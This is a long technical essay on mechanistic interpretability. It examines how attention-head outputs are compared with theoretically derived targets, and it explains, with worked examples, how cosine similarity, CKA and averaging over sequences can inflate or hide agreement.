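Piotrowski and colleagues show the agreement mostly in plots that put theory and trained model side by side. They made the plots using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and sometimes rotated the result slightly to line it up with the theory. The fractals look very similar, but readers can't tell from a plot how large the remaining errors are or how much the rotation helped.

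They report that the first two principal components of the residual stream after attention contain 89% of its variance at x = 0.15 and 80% at x = 0.5, both with α = 0.6. The target lies in a plane, so it can't account for the remaining variance.

The match is close for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gets gradually worse outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues leave the reason open, but the arithmetic suggests that the formula fits best where it differs least from full Bayesian updating. At α = 1/3, every state emits all three tokens equally often, so tokens carry no information and all shifts are zero. Near that value, each token is weak evidence, so the exact Bayesian update is almost a plain sum. Further away, a sum approximates the update poorly. For example, with x = 0.15 and α = 0.8, a long run of 0s gives a constrained "belief" of (1.37, −0.19, −0.19), which is not a set of probabilities.

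After the attention head, the MLP transforms the constrained fractal into the exact one. In the conference version, Piotrowski and colleagues extend the analysis to models with several layers, where later layers refine the representation that the first attention layer produces.

The formula misses the structure of some processes. For example, suppose a process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree, and then starts over. Any single earlier bit leaves the observer's belief about the current hidden state at its stationary value. All the faded shifts are therefore zero, and the derived target includes no contribution from earlier positions. But the first two bits of each group together determine the third, so a transformer that predicts this process well has to combine tokens in a way that a sum of separate corrections leaves out.

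### Predictions registered in advance

Adam Shai, who supervised the Mess3 work, has since published predictions for a harder case before running the experiment. The training data come from two independent Mess3 processes running side by side, with each pair of tokens merged into a single token. The question is how many heads the model needs and how they divide the work. The answer should depend on the two decay factors (the values of 1 − 3x), with n standing for the distance between source and destination:

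| Decay factors | Heads predicted | Predicted division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | both processes share the pattern 0.7ⁿ |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | one head with 0.7ⁿ, one with 0.3ⁿ |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | one head with 0.7ⁿ, two that split 0.3ⁿ by sign |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | both processes share a head at even distances; the other head takes the odd ones |

Two processes that fade at the same rate can share attention weights, because each weight multiplies a whole value vector, and that vector can carry information about both processes in separate directions.

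The case with a decay factor of −0.7 can't be run as written. In Mess3, the probability of staying put, 1 − 2x, can't be negative, so x is at most 0.5 and the decay factor is never below −0.5. Factors of 0.5 and −0.5 would test the same idea.

The prediction of three heads has a different problem, which is that two would be enough in principle. One head could have weights proportional to 0.7ⁿ + (−0.3)ⁿ, which are 0.4, 0.58 and 0.316 at distances 1, 2 and 3. The other could have weights proportional to 0.7ⁿ − (−0.3)ⁿ, which are 1, 0.4 and 0.37. Both patterns are positive at every distance. Half their sum is 0.7ⁿ and half their difference is (−0.3)ⁿ, so value vectors with suitable signs recover both processes. If a trained model used only two heads, the registered prediction would be wrong, but the model could still be computing constrained beliefs.

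No results for these four cases appear to have been published. The closest follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), merged five independent processes, three of them Mess3, into one stream with 432 different tokens. It examined the geometry of the activations rather than how computation is divided among heads. Tracking all combinations of hidden states jointly would require 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would require 10. During training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell to about 10, and a linear regression on the activations recovered the belief geometry of each process.

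This supports one assumption behind the registered predictions, that a transformer represents independent processes in separate directions. It doesn't show whether the processes' decay rates determine how many heads the model uses.

### Is every softmax head Bayesian?

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) sets out the assumptions under which a softmax attention head's output is exactly a posterior mean, the average of an unknown quantity given the evidence. The Mess3 result might suggest that softmax attention performs Bayesian inference in general, but Chedid's result depends on those assumptions.

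Chedid treats the unknown quantity as a vector that comes from one of the visible positions, and the query as noisy evidence about which one. The query is assumed to equal the key of the true source plus Gaussian noise, with a variance equal to the square root of the key's dimension. The log-likelihood of a source then contains the dot product of query and key, as in ordinary attention, minus a term that grows with the length of the key. A prior that gives longer keys exactly enough extra probability cancels this term. If all keys are equally long, this prior is uniform. The attention weights are then the posterior probabilities of the sources. If each value vector is also the average of the unknown vector when it comes from that source, the head output is the posterior mean, which has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate.

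Chedid's probabilities describe which position the information came from, and exactly one position is correct. In Mess3's constrained belief, by contrast, every token contributes evidence about a hidden state that isn't tied to any position, and the weights reflect how quickly that evidence goes out of date.

Chedid's result also needs further work before it can serve as a derived target. The suitable prior exists for any finite set of keys, so the description fits every softmax head, even one with random weights. A "target" computed from the head's own queries, keys and values would always match its output with a cosine of 1. To test the head, a researcher would have to get the source probabilities from the data instead. Chedid's error bound would then be useful. If the head's weights differ from the true probabilities by a total variation distance of D (half the sum of the absolute differences),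 and no value vector is longer than B, the output is off by at most 2BD. With D = 0.1 and value vectors no longer than 1, the error is at most 0.2.

A correct posterior mean can still lead to poor predictions, because averaging can destroy information that later layers need. In Chedid's example, a source supplies −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the prediction depends on the square of that value. The square is 1 in both cases, but the average is 0, and squaring it gives 0. The output is good enough only if it differs between any two contexts that require different predictions.

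The same condition applies to the constrained beliefs in Mess3. The MLP can turn them into exact beliefs only if the head has not merged contexts whose exact beliefs differ. Piotrowski and colleagues observed that distinct regions of the fractal stay well separated through the MLP, but they have not worked out the mapping.

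## What does cosine similarity leave out, and what value is expected by chance?

A cosine similarity of 0.9 sounds close to a perfect match, but it leaves a sizeable error. Let h be the head output, t the target and c their cosine, and multiply t by whatever number brings it closest to h. The squared length of the remaining error is then

(1 − c²) · |h|²

| Cosine | Share of squared length unexplained | Length of the error, relative to the output |
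|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.14 |

These figures are optimistic, because the best multiplier can differ from one sequence to the next. Suppose the target always has length 1 and the head output always points in the same direction as the target, so every cosine is 1, but the output has length 1 on half the sequences and length 3 on the other half. The best single multiplier for the whole dataset is 2, which leaves an error of length 1 on every sequence. That error is 20% of the output's average squared length, about the same as for a cosine of 0.9.

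### When length matters to the model

In most current language models, each attention layer and MLP reads the residual stream through RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that a layer therefore can't detect the residual stream's length. The length of a single head's output still matters, because the head adds it to the stream before the division. If the residual stream has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by about 6 degrees, and adding one of length 3 turns it by about 17 degrees.

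Later layers also respond to this length. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues found that the vectors written by neighbouring layers tend to point partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they scaled up what one layer wrote, the opposing part of the next layer's output grew roughly in proportion, levelling off only at extreme sizes. A target with the right direction but the wrong length would therefore also give a wrong prediction of the next layer's output.

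Gemma 2 applies a second normalisation to each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Doubling an attention layer's whole output before this step has almost no effect, but doubling one head's contribution still changes the balance between heads. Length matters most directly near the end of the network. A head that raises a token's log-odds by 1 multiplies the token's odds by 2.7, while a head that writes the same vector at twice the length multiplies them by 7.4.

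### Arbitrary scales within a vector

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length but depends on the relative scale of its coordinates, which can be arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by some number, and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by that number, leaves all the predictions the same but changes the cosines between items. For one common way of training such a model, they found a choice of scales that makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

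The cosine between an attention head's results before its output matrix can also change without changing what the head writes. For example, the results (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first row of the value matrix turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. Dividing the first column of the output matrix by three cancels the change, so the head writes the same vectors as before. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, raise the same objection to a popular score for comparing the weights of two heads.

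Steck and colleagues show that penalising the size of each set of vectors separately during training, much as weight decay does, removes some of this freedom by determining the scales. They leave open whether the resulting cosines are good measures of similarity. They also suggest projecting the vectors back into the original space before comparing them. The equivalent for an attention head is to take its output after multiplying by the output matrix.

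*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) compares cosines between words with human ratings of their similarity and reports that the cosines were too low for frequent words. The effect was small (a correlation of −0.18 between error and frequency), but it means the same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity for common and rare tokens.

### A constant part shared by output and target

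A high cosine can also arise when the target predicts nothing about the particular sequence. Write the output and the target as

h = u + a and t = u + b

where u is the same vector on every sequence. The parts a and b vary between sequences, average to zero and are independent of each other. Let m² be the squared length of u, and s² the average squared length of a and of b.

The dot product h · t has four terms. One is u · u = m², and the other three average to zero. The squared length of each vector averages m² + s². In high dimensions these quantities stay close to their averages, so

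cosine ≈ m² / (m² + s²)

If m² is nine times s², the cosine is 0.9. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of approximation for the similarity between tokens in a sequence. They model each token's vector as a shared mean plus a varying part, and their formula closely matched the average cosines they measured in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT2-XL.

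If the varying parts have a cosine of r between them, the overall cosine is (m² + r s²) / (m² + s²). With m² = 9s², an r of 0.5 gives 0.95. Even an r of −1 gives 0.8, so a target that predicts the exact opposite of every change in the head output would still score fairly high.

Centring fixes this. The researcher subtracts the average output over all sequences from each output, does the same for the targets, and takes the cosine between the centred outputs and targets. In the example with independent parts, the centred cosine is about 0.

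In Mess3, the exact belief after the tokens 0 and then 1 is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). Its cosine similarity with the stationary belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which ignores the tokens, is 0.92. Its cosine similarity with the belief for the same tokens in the opposite order, (0.513, 0.316, 0.171), is 0.90, but this falls to 0.34 if we first subtract the stationary belief from both.

If the hypothesis predicts the constant part, centring discards that prediction, so it is best to compare the average output and the average target separately. If outputs and targets both depend on position, subtracting one overall average isn't enough, and the researcher should subtract the average at each position.

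### Probability vectors

Beliefs and attention patterns are lists of probabilities. Since they contain no negative numbers, their cosines can't be negative either, and unrelated ones start out high. Draw two distributions over n outcomes at random, with every distribution equally likely. Their dot product averages 1/n, and their squared lengths average 2/(n + 1), so the cosine is roughly

(n + 1) / (2n)

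This approaches 0.5 as the number of outcomes grows. For three outcomes it gives 0.67, slightly below the exact average of about 0.70. A cosine of 0.7 between a predicted and an actual attention pattern over three positions is therefore no better than chance.

### The spread for independent directions

When neither vector has a constant part, the expected cosine between unrelated directions is zero, but individual values scatter around it. To find the spread, rotate both vectors until one of them lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d:

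- 0.71 in a plane
- 0.125 in 64 dimensions
- 0.036 in 768 dimensions
- 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions

The shape of the distribution of cosines between random vectors also changes with the dimension d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the density at a cosine of z as proportional to (1 − z²) to the power (d − 3)/2. In high dimensions this is a narrow peak around zero, and in 64 dimensions a cosine of 0.9 is more than seven standard deviations from zero. In three dimensions the density is flat, so 5% of random pairs have a cosine above 0.9. In two dimensions it is highest at −1 and 1, and 14% of random pairs exceed 0.9.

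### Effective dimension

These figures assume that the vectors are spread equally in all directions. *Axis Tour* (2024) derives the 1/√d rule for vectors with independent coordinates, provided no single coordinate dominates the dot product. Trained networks often violate this condition.

If one coordinate of a 64-dimensional vector is always 10 or −10 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the large coordinate supplies 100 of the average squared length of 163. Two unrelated vectors like this have a cosine near 0.61 if the signs of their large coordinates agree and near −0.61 if they don't. This spread is about five times the 0.125 expected for random directions in 64 dimensions. A target that got the sign of the large coordinate right would score about 0.61 even if its other 63 coordinates were unrelated to the correct values.

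The participation ratio summarises this as an effective number of dimensions. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. In the example it is 2.6. If both vectors have the same spread of variances, the standard deviation of their cosine is roughly one over the square root of the participation ratio, which is 0.61 here.

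Patrawala and colleagues measured the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. They took the cosine between what neighbouring layers write on *different* tokens, which should be unrelated. The standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and corresponds to an effective dimension of about 940. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore about three standard deviations from zero in this model, rather than the six expected from its full 4,096 dimensions.

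Attention outputs use fewer dimensions than other parts of the network. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that, in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they have an effective rank of about 60% of the width, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the final layer of the models examined in *ReasonCACHE* (2026), the value vectors of most heads had 90% of their squared length in fewer than half of the available dimensions. These two measures and the participation ratio are defined differently, so their values are not interchangeable, but a low value on any of them means that large cosines are more likely by chance than the nominal width suggests.

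In Llama 3.1 8B, each head computes a vector of 128 numbers, which the output matrix maps into a subspace of the residual stream with only 128 dimensions. If the target is built from the head's own value vectors, the cosine similarities expected by chance therefore have a spread of at least 1/√128, or about 0.088.

For a target that comes from elsewhere, such as an unembedding vector, the slice also limits the score. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has only about 18% of its length inside a given 128-dimensional slice, so even a head that wrote the closest vector it could would have a cosine of about 0.18 with that target. Unembedding vectors are not random with respect to a head that copies tokens, so the real limit should be higher. Calculating that limit first helps avoid mistaking a low cosine for a failed prediction.

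### Anisotropy in current models

Researchers call a set of vectors anisotropic if the vectors cluster around a common direction or vary mostly along a few directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured both properties in 21 language models, using the layers where the models' representations of different languages overlap most. The average cosine between randomly paired residual-stream vectors ranged from 0.86 in BLOOM-560M to 0.99 in several models, including Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B.

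The two properties need different remedies. OPT-6.7B also has an average cosine of 0.99, but this comes from a shared constant part, which centring removes. After centring, it takes 3,477 directions to cover 98% of the variance. In Qwen3-8B, only two directions cover 98% of the variance after centring, so centred cosines in that layer behave almost as they would in a plane, with a chance spread that can approach 0.7.

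The remaining 2% can contain information that the dominant directions lack. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise the language of the text from these vectors. Those that used only the dominant directions did no better than chance, while those that used only the rest were right 96–99% of the time. A target could therefore have a centred cosine of 0.99 with such a vector and contain no information about the text's language.

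These measurements are all of the residual stream, and individual heads may be much less affected. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, the baseline was far lower for single heads than for the whole layer. Not every comparison depends on the constant part, either. One of Holmström and colleagues' measures depends only on which vectors are each other's nearest neighbours, and centring changed it by 0.003 on average.

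*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two quick diagnostics that a researcher could also apply to head outputs: the average cosine between random pairs, and the length of the average vector divided by the vectors' average length. If each vector is a constant part plus independent variation, the first is about the square of the second, so with m² = 9s² they are 0.90 and 0.95. If the measured values are far from this relation, that model is probably too simple.

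*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which found cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen-family models, rescales each cosine using this random-pair average μ:

(cosine − μ) / (1 − μ)

With μ = 0.9, a raw cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.5, the same r that produced 0.95 in the constant-part example. Under that model, rescaling therefore gives the same result as centring. Rescaling doesn't help when a few directions dominate, because they increase the spread of chance cosines without necessarily changing their average.

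### Fitting a map before comparing

If the target and the head output live in different spaces, the researcher needs a map between them and often fits one by linear regression. Even a meaningless target then appears to match. Suppose the target consists of 64 random numbers for each sequence, and we use them to predict a coordinate of the head output over 129 sequences. The expected R² is the number of predictors divided by the number of sequences minus one:

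64 / 128 = 0.5

The cosine between the centred output and the fitted prediction is the square root of R², so it is about 0.71. On new sequences, the same map would do worse than always predicting the average, with an R² of about −1. With 10,000 sequences, the expected R² on the fitted data falls to 0.006.

Measures that implicitly allow any invertible linear map have the same problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that no such measure is meaningful when the vectors have more dimensions than there are data points.

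The usual remedy is to test the map on held-out sequences, but this only works if those sequences produce new vectors. A free linear map fitted to Mess3's three clusters of value vectors would pass a held-out test whatever the head had learned, because more sequences only produce copies of the same three vectors.

### Other measures

Several alternatives keep some of the information that cosine similarity discards. Relative error is the root-mean-square distance between output and target, divided by the root-mean-square length of the output. R² compares the squared error with the variation of the output around its average. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does not require the output and target to be in the same space. It takes the dot product of the centred outputs for every pair of sequences, does the same for the targets, and computes the cosine between the two tables of dot products.

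The table below gives each measure's value in four artificial cases with many sequences. The cases have no constant part unless stated otherwise.

| Case | Cosine | Centred cosine | Relative error | R² | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant part, independent varying parts, m² = 9s² | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | −1 | 0 |
| Target is twice the output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Target is the output plus a constant with m² = 9s² | 0.32 | 1 | 3 | −8 | 1 |
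| Target is the output rotated by a right angle | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | −1 | 1 |

R² detects the error in all four cases, as long as the researcher doesn't fit a scale, offset or rotation first. It is the strictest of these measures and suits a target that specifies the full vector. If the theory doesn't specify the scale, the centred cosine tests the rest of the prediction. Relative error has the same weakness as the raw cosine in the first row, where the constant part makes an uninformative target look fairly accurate.

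CKA is unchanged by rotation, which is convenient when the target is a point in a triangle and the output has 64 numbers. But this means CKA can miss errors when the hypothesis specifies which direction the head should write in. An induction head that wrote "b" wherever it should write "d", and vice versa, could still have a CKA of 1 with the correct target.

The centring in CKA comes from earlier work on combining similarity functions. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) reports that without it, alignment did not track a method's accuracy well. But centring doesn't remove all of the chance similarity. The tables that CKA compares include each sequence's dot product with itself, which is always positive, so two unrelated tables share a row of large positive entries along the diagonal. This is the constant-part problem again. From a formula given by Murphy,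 Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, the chance value for two sets of n random vectors in d dimensions is about

d / (d + n + 1)

The standard CKA expected by chance is 0.33 for 64 dimensions and 129 sequences, and 0.80 for 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 sequences. Murphy and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity. Standard CKA was high and stayed the same when they shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the images. A debiased version that corrects for the diagonal gave zero.

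The bias can affect conclusions about whole families of models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examined the claim that more capable language models represent the world more like vision models do. The correlation between linear CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after they corrected for chance similarity. Researchers dispute how much of this fall is due to chance similarity. Gröger and colleagues used the highest score over all pairs of layers, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting such a maximum can itself reverse a trend with model size.

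Debiasing doesn't protect CKA from outliers. Davari and colleagues compared a set of vectors with a copy in which one vector had moved, and calculated how CKA changes as that vector moves further away. With 10,000 vectors of similar length and a participation ratio of 100, CKA falls towards 0.001, even though the other 9,999 vectors are the same in both sets. The distant vector's dot product with itself becomes so large that the other dot products hardly affect the result. Davari and colleagues also altered trained networks to make CKA high or low while hardly changing the networks' behaviour.

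A few dominant directions can also distort similarity scores. In Holmström and colleagues' comparison, average CKA between languages stayed between 0.58 and 0.73 for all 21 models and had a correlation of only 0.14 with how well skills learned in English carried over to other languages. They attribute the narrow range to the direction that all the vectors share. But linear CKA subtracts the average, so the few directions with most of the variance are a more likely cause.

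In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no estimator of CKA is unbiased, so debiased versions can only reduce the bias. They study the distance between the two tables instead of the cosine. The squared distance has an unbiased estimator. It also reflects differences in scale, because it isn't divided by length, but it still ignores rotations. Much of their method corrects for recording only some of a system's neurons, which matters for brains but not for an attention head, where a researcher can read every coordinate.

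## How can averaging over sequences create agreement or hide failure?

A check on 10,000 sequences produces 10,000 head outputs and 10,000 targets. To get a single number, a researcher can average the outputs and the targets separately and take the cosine between the two averages, or take a cosine for each sequence and average those. The two methods can give very different results.

### Two orders of averaging

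Suppose a head's output on each sequence is a fixed target plus noise that differs from sequence to sequence, averages to zero and has 99 times the target's squared length. Each sequence's output then has about 100 times the target's squared length, so its cosine with the target is about 1/√100 = 0.1.

Averaging the outputs leaves the signal unchanged but divides the squared length of the noise by the number of sequences, N. If R is the ratio of noise to signal in squared length, the cosine between the averaged output and the target is about

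1/√(1 + R/N)

With R = 99, the cosine similarity between the averaged output and the target is 0.71 for 100 sequences, 0.95 for 1,000 and 0.995 for 10,000. The head's output does consistently tend in the predicted direction, but the target accounts for only 1% of its squared length on any one sequence.

Averaging the vectors also discards the target's predictions for individual sequences. If two sequences have head outputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) and targets (1, −1) and (1, 1), the cosine is 0 on each sequence, but both averages are (1, 0), so their cosine is 1. Averaging can hide agreement too. In Mess3, the shifts for the three tokens sum to zero, so the constrained beliefs average to the stationary belief over all possible sequences. Subtracting that belief leaves an average target of zero, which has no direction to compare, even if the head follows the target perfectly.

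The cosine similarity between averages is therefore suitable only for testing a hypothesis about the average output. The gradient-descent and Mess3 targets differ between sequences, so testing them requires a separate cosine for each sequence.

Averaging attention patterns can also hide how a head behaves on individual sequences. Piotrowski and colleagues show the patterns of their two-head model as averages over all sequences. A head that always splits its weight equally between two positions has the same average pattern as a head that attends only to one of them on half the sequences and only to the other on the rest.

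Some steering vectors are stable averages over scattered vectors. To make one, researchers take the difference between a model's activations when it gives one answer and when it gives the opposite answer, and average this difference over many questions. They then add the average to the residual stream to push the model towards the first answer. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared averages over small samples with an average over 500 questions. For most of the 36 datasets, 150 questions were enough to give an average whose cosine similarity with the 500-question average was above 0.95.

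That is weaker evidence of a common direction than it seems, because the 500 questions included the 150. Even if the differences were pure noise, this overlap would give a cosine of √(150/500) = 0.55. Under the signal-and-noise model above, we would expect a cosine of 0.95 if each single difference had a cosine of only about 0.2 with the signal. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found datasets whose individual differences were scattered, or even perpendicular to their average, and steering worked worst on those datasets.

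The order of operations also matters for percentages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a circuit, or set of components, that earlier work had identified in GPT-2 as choosing the right name in sentences about two people. They replaced the outputs of the other components with averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name survived. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a substantially higher figure than averaging the preferences first and calculating a single percentage from those averages.

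Small denominators are a likely reason. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's preferences are 3 and 0.4. Dividing the circuit's average preference by the full model's gives 83%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 400%, which average 238%.

### Sequences on which rival hypotheses agree

Averaging per-sequence cosines avoids these problems, but a high mean can still hide a wrong hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that an induction head copies the token after the *last* earlier occurrence of the current token, while the trained head really copies the token after the *first*. Both rules give the same answer whenever the current token has occurred only once before. If that is true of 95% of the sequences, and the cosine is 0 on the rest, the mean is

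0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 = 0.95

A head that averages over all earlier occurrences would score even higher. With two occurrences, its cosine with the target is 0.71, so the mean cosine over sequences would be 0.985.

Drawing more sequences of the same kind doesn't lower the mean. What helps is choosing sequences on which the hypotheses disagree. Because targets come from formulas, the researcher can do this before running the model:

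1. Write down the most plausible rival hypotheses and derive a target from each.
2. Compute all the targets for a large pool of sequences.
3. Keep the sequences on which the targets have a low cosine with each other.
4. Score the head against every target on those sequences, and report the result separately from the overall mean.

Suitable sequences for testing the induction head are those in which the current token has appeared twice before, each time followed by a different token. A head that copies from the last occurrence scores 1 against the "last occurrence" target and 0 against the "first occurrence" target. A score of 0.71 against both would suggest that the head averages the two targets.

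In Mess3, the constrained and exact beliefs are harder to separate. After a long run of 0s followed by two 1s, their cosine is still 0.96 even with the stationary belief subtracted. The exact belief is (0.218, 0.653, 0.129) and the constrained one is (0.306, 0.657, 0.037). They assign nearly the same probability to state B but divide the rest very differently between A and C.

How the researcher weights the sequences therefore affects what the mean can show. Piotrowski and colleagues counted every possible sequence once. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, a run of ten identical tokens is about ten times as likely as this equal weighting implies. Weighting by probability shows how well a target describes the head on typical data, but it gives more weight to runs like this, on which the two hypotheses agree in direction. Equal weighting counts rare sequences more, and some of these separate the hypotheses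 better. It makes sense to report both means because they measure different things.

A head may behave differently on unusual sequences than on ordinary data, so when possible, it is better to pick the discriminating cases from natural text than to invent them.

The worse of two explanations can also score higher on the usual prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several automated methods for finding circuits, with 30 random seeds per task. In some cases, the circuit with the better standard score did worse on held-out behaviour than another circuit the same method had already found.

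### Position, size and sign

Output and target can also agree because both depend on something simple, such as position in the sequence. Suppose both contain a shared vector that points one way in the first half of every sequence and the opposite way in the second half. The shared vector has a squared length of 9, and the remaining parts of output and target are unrelated, each with a squared length of 1. The shared vector averages to zero over the whole sequence, so subtracting the overall average doesn't remove it, and the cosine is about 0.9. Within either half, the shared vector is constant and accounts for all the agreement, as in the shared-mean example of the previous section. Sequence length has the same effect if the researcher reads only the last token, because longer sequences end at later positions.

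Balancing a dataset doesn't necessarily stop an average from hiding failures. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised whether the desired answer to a multiple-choice question was A or B, so that the steering vector would not simply encode the letter. Steering still worked better for one letter than for the other on many datasets, which was visible only when the results were split by letter. The favoured letter varied between datasets.

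**Size.** A cosine gives a tiny output as much weight as a large one. Suppose 90% of a head's outputs have length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.99 with the target, while the other 10% have length 10 and a cosine of 0. The mean cosine is 0.89, but the failures contain 99.9% of the squared length that the head writes. A pooled cosine takes size into account:

Σ h · t / √(Σ |h|² · Σ |t|²), with each sum over all sequences

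If each target has the same norm as its output, the pooled cosine in this example is about 0.001. A few very large outputs can dominate the pooled cosine, so it should be reported alongside the mean cosine.

Cosines with opposite signs cancel when averaged. If the cosine is 0.9 on half the sequences and −0.9 on the other half, the mean is 0, the same as for a head unrelated to the target. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.9, but a head that always writes the reverse of the target would then pass. Absolute values also raise the average expected by chance from 0 to 0.10 in 64 dimensions and to 0.64 in two dimensions.

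Similar reversals occur in steering. Braun and colleagues found that adding a steering vector made the intended answer less likely on about a third of questions (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset), although the average effect was positive. Tan and colleagues found that the effects in some datasets formed two clusters, one of them sometimes negative, so the average described neither cluster well.

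The choice of average can greatly change the result. For the Mess3 embeddings, the cosine with the target is about −1 at the first two positions and 1 elsewhere. The mean is 0.6 if all ten positions count equally. If the researcher instead scores the last position of every sequence of up to ten tokens, the mean is 0.9997, because only 12 of the 88,572 sequences end at the first or second position. Averaging the absolute values of the cosines gives 1 in both cases.

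### Mismatched pairs and centring

A researcher can test how much of a score depends on the particular sequence by comparing the head's output on one sequence with the target for another. If mismatched pairs score as high as matched ones, the target predicts nothing specific to individual sequences.

Both vectors in a pair must come from the same position. In the example with the shared vector, pairs from random positions would agree half the time and point in opposite directions half the time, so their average cosine would be about 0 and the matched score of 0.9 would look impressive. But mismatched pairs from the same position also score 0.9, so position explains all of the agreement.

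The next step is to centre the vectors at each position separately, which lowers the matched score in the example to about 0. Centring works poorly at positions with few distinct outputs. The first position in Mess3 has only three, one for each token, so it is better to report the earliest positions separately.

Centring automatically makes the pooled cosine over all mismatched pairs at a position close to zero, so mismatched pairs that share a feature, such as the latest token, are a more useful baseline. When every Mess3 sequence appears once, tokens at different positions are independent. Each token's shift is also multiplied by 0.55 at every step, so the latest token in a long sequence accounts for 1 − 0.55² ≈ 70% of the constrained belief's mean squared distance from the stationary belief.

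Mismatched pairs with the same latest token therefore have a pooled cosine of 0.70, even if the model follows the target perfectly. A model that wrote only the latest token's shift would have a cosine of √0.70 ≈ 0.84 with the correct target. The measured cosine has to exceed 0.84, not just zero, to show that the model uses earlier tokens.

Splitting the data into groups can also suggest differences that aren't real. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using prompts with rare, common or mixed tokens. The circuits' connections differed between frequency bands, but repeating the extraction within one band also produced different circuits. Connections found in one band also helped in the others, so the differences between bands did not show that the models handled rare and common tokens differently.

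Makou and colleagues addressed this by testing every circuit on every group of prompts. To confirm that such a test could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two separate rules, and the test did detect the difference.

### The spread of scores and the number of sequences

A mean cosine of 0.95 can come from a cosine of 0.95 on every sequence, or from a cosine of 1 on 95% of sequences and 0 on the rest. A histogram of the per-sequence cosines distinguishes the two cases. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit matched the full model on average but not on many individual prompts, with some scores reaching tens of thousands of percent. They recommend evaluating both the average and the worst case.

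In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the worst cases of three published circuits. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far each circuit's predictions were from the full model's. For the same name-choosing task, the mean divergence was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64.

Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. For a third circuit, which handles ranges of years, the worst cases were milder and had a simple explanation. A gap between the mean and the maximum is therefore a reason to read the worst sequences, but it does not by itself prove that the hypothesis is wrong.

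A score on a single sample can also mislead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that it can rise and fall as a circuit grows, because a poor approximation may happen to be right at that point. The worst sequences are most informative when they share something the researcher can test on new examples.

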